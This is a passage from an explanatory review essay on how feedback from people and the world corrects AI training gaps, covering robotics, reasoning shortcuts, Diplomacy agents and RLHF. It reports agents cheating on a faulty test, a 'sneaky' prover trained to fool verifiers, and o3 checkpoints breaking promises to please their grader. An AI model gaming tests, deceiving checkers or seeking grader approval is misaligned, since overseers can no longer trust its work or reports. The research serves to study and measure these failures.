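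One exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with one bad test, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work. The finding that agents with identical settings can behave well alone and badly around other agents seems much more likely to hold elsewhere.

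The rule was in the agents' instructions the whole time, so they did not have to forget it to break it. The habit of cheating also did not last very well. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record, but the rate was only 39% when a fresh agent took over with just the first one's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

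So far, most of the bad influence was in the record and the conversation, and clearing them largely removed it. It might be harder to remove if developers trained the next model on the accepted submissions, which is roughly what a self-training loop does, because those would include cheats that the faulty test had approved. Vaid leaves open whether that would make the cheating permanent.

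## Which feedback from people and the world repairs which gap?

Some outside correction might have kept the self-training loops of the last section safer, but the kind of correction a system needs depends on what its training left out. A robot that drops a mug learns something about mugs, but not which side of the road people drive on, and a thousand satisfied users can't teach it how slippery wet china is.

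### From simulation to a real robot

Robotics offers a fairly direct test of Sutton's warning about what simulators leave out, because engineers can train a control program in simulation and then run it on a real machine. Results from 2026 are better than his warning suggests, at least for some tasks.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a program that learned to move objects from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real ones. Scripted planners produced the demonstrations in virtual rooms. The simulator varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions so that the program couldn't rely on any one setting. The program was then tested on a real robot arm, which picked up and put down objects in four places that were new to it and succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. A leading rival, π0.5, succeeded in 39.2%, although its training included more than 10,000 hours of data from real robots.

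The program still had some contact with the real world, because it was built on a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text, probably including many photographs of cups. The program also did much worse with doors. A second robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, trained a humanoid robot in a simulated copy of the room where it would work. They photographed the room with a phone, and an AI agent built a matching simulation. People steered the simulated robot through 45 demonstrations. Software turned these into 4,800 variations, keeping only attempts that succeeded under simulated physics. After training on simulated demonstrations alone, the real robot completed an average of 66.7% of its attempts at three long tasks, 20 percentage points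 more than after training on real demonstrations in matching configurations. Producing the simulated demonstrations was also 1.8 times as fast as collecting real ones.

Other tasks transfer badly. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five programs trained only in simulation succeeded 25% of the time on average across four real tasks, and hung a mug on a rack in one of ten attempts. The tasks hardest on the real robot were also hardest in simulation, so a poor match between simulator and world probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

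*InstructMove* (2026) measured the effect of adding a small amount of real data. It compared four ways of training the same kind of program, which then had 50 tries at reaching and lifting the right object.

| Training demonstrations | Reached it | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real | 19 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 200 simulated | 26 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated | 28 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated and 200 real | 34 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

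The mixture did best, but three extra lifts in 50 tries could easily be luck, and the real demonstrations used the same objects as the test.

Some photographs of the real setting or a few hundred real demonstrations seem able to close much of the physical gap for ordinary handling of objects. Real trials also help with Sutton's worry about unknown omissions, because when a mug falls off the rack, people can see that something is wrong even if nobody had thought to check for it. They help less where a failure is hard to see or too harmful to risk.

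### Right answers from the wrong concepts

When a robot hangs up a mug, we learn that it can do the task, but not which concepts it used. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem in systems that combine a neural network with written rules. The network predicts which concepts apply to a picture, and the rules determine an answer from those concepts. Training usually checks only the answer, so the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, which gets the answers right with the wrong concepts.

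In the simplest example, a system has to add pairs of handwritten digits. The rules of addition are built in, but the network has to learn to recognize the digits from only two examples. One is a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 5, labelled 9, and the other is a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 2, labelled 5.

Suppose the network reads the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Its sums are 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers are right even though it misread every digit. Ten readings of the first pair add up to 9 and six readings of the second add up to 5, so 60 combined readings get a perfect score. Only one of them identifies all four digits correctly.

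Two labels remove the ambiguity if there is one in each pair. Once someone tells the system that the first picture shows a 4, the other digit in that pair must be a 5. Labeling the 3 settles the 2 in the same way. Labeling both the 4 and the 5 would waste a label and leave the second pair with six possible readings.

More sums can sometimes replace labels. If the system also learns that two pictures of a 4 make 8, it must read the 4 as 4. A further example in which 4 and 3 make 7 then determines how it must read the remaining digits.

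In other tasks, no number of extra answers would help. Let f(x) be the network's reading of a picture x, f\*(x) the correct reading, and β the rules that turn a reading into an answer. Training has nothing to correct as long as

β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x))

for every picture. If the rules give the same answer for two different readings, this can be true even though f is wrong, and unlimited data won't change that.

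Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes each for the other will still stop at all the right times, so it would get a perfect score even if its training included every possible combination of pedestrians and lights. But an ambulance may go through red lights in an emergency. If it uses the same network, it will mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

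This is a small version of the switch in Putnam's permutation argument, but it is easier to expose. A person only has to label some pictures of pedestrians or add a rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

Reasoning shortcuts do no harm if people only need the right answer in the same kind of case, but they matter when someone relies on the concepts for something else, such as a new task or an explanation of what the car did. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent them without a lot of expensive labeling. The problem could affect any system that learns from a verifier, because the verifier checks answers but not the concepts behind them. Even if a system learns from the world that two things differ, it still needs people to tell it which one we call a pedestrian.

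### Diplomacy and human conventions

A convention is right only if the other players share it, unlike a label for a pedestrian, which doesn't depend on who else is on the road. The board game Diplomacy is the best-studied case of a system learning human conventions after self-play failed to produce them.

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. They write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the supporting order has to match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to guess what their allies expect. Unless somebody wins outright, a player who holds C centers scores C² divided by the sum of the squares of all seven players' center counts. Equally good players therefore average one seventh, or about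 14.3%.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned through self-play without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, it beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the full game, it scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games.

DORA did badly among copies of SearchBot, but SearchBot also scored just 1.1% among six copies of DORA, so DORA wasn't simply the weaker player. Even two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't work together, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each played among six copies of the other. Strength still mattered, since DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of a weaker program trained on human games. As with the private codes in Hanabi, self-play had found one of many possible ways to cooperate, which differed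 from the way humans do it.

Imitating people has the opposite weakness. An imitator knows the conventions but plays worse than the experts it learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches. Their agent looks for moves with a high expected score, called utility, but pays a penalty for moving away from what people do. If τ(a) is the human frequency of an action a, as estimated by a network that imitates people, and u(a) is the action's utility, then the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

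τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ).

The number λ sets how closely the agent follows human play. Suppose people choose one action, with utility 1.0, 90% of the time and another, with utility 1.2, 10% of the time. An agent that only maximized utility would always choose the second. The rule gives the first action a probability of about 0.55 with λ = 0.1 and about 0.88 with λ = 1.

The rule suits conventions well. If two actions have the same utility, the exponential factors are equal and the agent follows the human frequencies. If one action is much better, the agent can depart from what people usually do. But an action that people never choose has a frequency of zero, so the agent will never choose it either, however good it is. An agent that followed this rule strictly might never have found the plans that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

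In no-press Diplomacy with λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. Jacob and colleagues also found that in chess and Go, adding some search to an imitator made it stronger and better at predicting people's moves. Human players plan ahead, so a program that plans a little resembles them more.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the rule during self-play itself. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as staying close to human habits but is freer to depart from them. They tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one agent and six human players. They also entered DORA and BRBot, which was trained to find the best replies to imitated human play.

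| Agent | Human data in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| BRBot | Moves | 23% |
| Diplodocus, two versions | Moves | 26% and 27% |

Each agent played 50 games, and the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Starting from human data and then training by self-play alone wasn't enough, because agents without the penalty drifted away from human play during training. The agent has to be kept close to human play throughout training, much as original data has to stay in the mix to prevent model collapse.

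The full game lets players negotiate in private. The same research group at Meta built Cicero to play this version. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes its entry in an online league in 2022. Cicero learned to write messages from 12.9 million messages that people had sent one another during games. It uses the rule above to predict what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then chooses its best move in response, with a much weaker pull toward human habits, and writes messages that fit its plan.

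When experts judged messages in 126 situations, 76% of the language model's messages were consistent with the planned moves. Giving the model the state of the board and the plan raised this to 93%. This is a modest kind of grounding, since it ties words only to pieces on a map and the speaker's next moves.

Cicero's average score over 40 games of Diplomacy was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents didn't know that they were playing against a program. Some of its messages contained mistakes or contradicted its plans, but the five-minute negotiation periods may have kept these messages from making them suspicious.

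Together, these results support the view that agents can't learn human conventions from self-play but can learn them from records of human behavior. Those records also contain habits that nobody would want to copy, so how often people do something is a poor guide to whether they think anyone ought to do it. For example, people lie a lot in Diplomacy, and Cicero was largely honest only because its designers tied its messages to the moves it intended to make.

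### Solutions that people can check

A system can have the right answer and concepts and still be impossible to follow. This matters if people are supposed to correct the system, because they have to understand it to do so.

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A strong model, the prover, writes a solution, and a much weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether it is correct. Unlike Lean or a code executor, this verifier is a trained network and can be fooled. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it plays the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats. They hoped the helpful prover would have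 to write solutions clear enough for even a weak reader to tell them from tricks.

People with limited time then judged the solutions. When training had rewarded only correct answers, they made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models. Rewarding only correctness had made the solutions harder to read. In the prover-verifier game, by contrast, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on.

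They also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Because the game improved deception as well as the clarity of honest work, its benefit depends on developers being able to deploy the helpful prover and be sure they have the right one. The helpful prover was clearer but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. The method also needs an answer key to decide which prover to reward. School mathematics has one, but there is often none for questions such as whether a remark was cruel, and without one it is much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

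### What ratings and conversation add

RLHF supplies human judgments for tasks that have no answer key. For example, a rater can prefer the kinder of two condolence letters without being able to define kindness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that ratings that favor true answers can also give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts.

The rule from Diplomacy also describes the ideal result of RLHF when trainers penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. The starting model's probability for an answer replaces the human frequency, and the reward model's score replaces utility. Ratings therefore mostly change how often the model gives answers it might have given anyway. A language model starts with an enormous stock of human responses for raters to choose from. Raters comparing the outputs of a system never trained on human text might find nothing worth preferring.

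A rating has the same weakness as a sum in the digit example, because it gives the result without the parts that produced it. Suppose a rater rejects a joke about someone who has just lost their job. The rating fits a rule against joking about work, upsetting the reader, or mocking people when they are down. More ratings would eliminate some of these possibilities, but a one-sentence explanation such as "She had only just been fired" could do so at once. It identifies the part of the situation that mattered, much as labeling the 4 identifies the other digit as a 5.

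Conversation can give the model the reason for a correction, which ratings lack, and it lets the model ask about a doubtful case before acting. But a correction in one conversation normally leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it reaches other users only if developers train on it. The model also has to respond to the reason for the correction. The models that Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka tested tended to just give in.

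### Pleasing the grader

Even good feedback may teach the wrong lesson. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run right. A language model may similarly learn to produce whatever is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can distinguish such a model from one that does what the developers want for its own sake.

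*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then face the same situation, in which the model has promised a supervisor something and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. If the copies behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader wants, the model is seeking reward. Stating the preferences in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realize that it was being tested.

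They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it read any of the documents, so the striking result is the 9%. The model could keep a promise, and mostly did when it thought honesty would score well.

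In 14 sets of coding tasks, the documents were about style, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions again tended to side more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of this trend varied by task. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

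These were unfinished versions of one model and lacked the safety training that released models get. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that this training reliably solves the problem, because a model that seeks reward can also do well in safety training.

Reasoning shortcuts help explain their doubt. "What the developers want" and "what the grader rewards" lead to the same action throughout training, as the pedestrian and the red light do. A person can label a pedestrian to separate those two concepts. But a label about the developers' wishes can affect training only through a grader, and a model that aims for the grader's approval will then learn to give the labeled answer. More varied examples and better raters bring the grader's verdict closer to what people want, but they can't by themselves make the model aim for what people want instead of the grader's approval.

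The o3 experiment shows that the problem can still be measured from outside. Developers could use such measurements to choose between training methods, but training directly on the results would turn the measurement into another grader.

| Feedback | Gap it helps to close | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials and scans of real places | Physical facts missing from a simulator | 79.2% success at moving real objects without real-robot training data; small improvements in reaching and lifting after adding 200 real demonstrations | Hard tasks still transfer badly; some failures are too harmful to test |
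| Labels on concepts, or tasks that separate them | Right answers from wrong concepts | Two labels reduce 60 readings of the digit sums to one | Labels are expensive |
| Records of human behavior, used throughout training | Conventions | Diplodocus scored 26–27% among people, and DORA, without human data, 13% | Copies bad habits too; discourages moves people never make |
| A weaker verifier that the solution must convince | Solutions people can't follow | People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately | Needs known answers; tricks became more convincing too |
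| Ratings of outputs | Which responses people prefer | RLHF can reward qualities that no program can score | Gives a verdict without reasons |
| Correction in conversation | Why people object, and what a value covers | Mostly argument so far; models often give in to pressure | Seldom changes the model itself |
| Tests that change a model's beliefs about its grader | Detects a model that seeks reward, but doesn't repair it | Late o3 broke promises 87% or 9% of the time, depending on its belief | Training on the result would create another grader to please |
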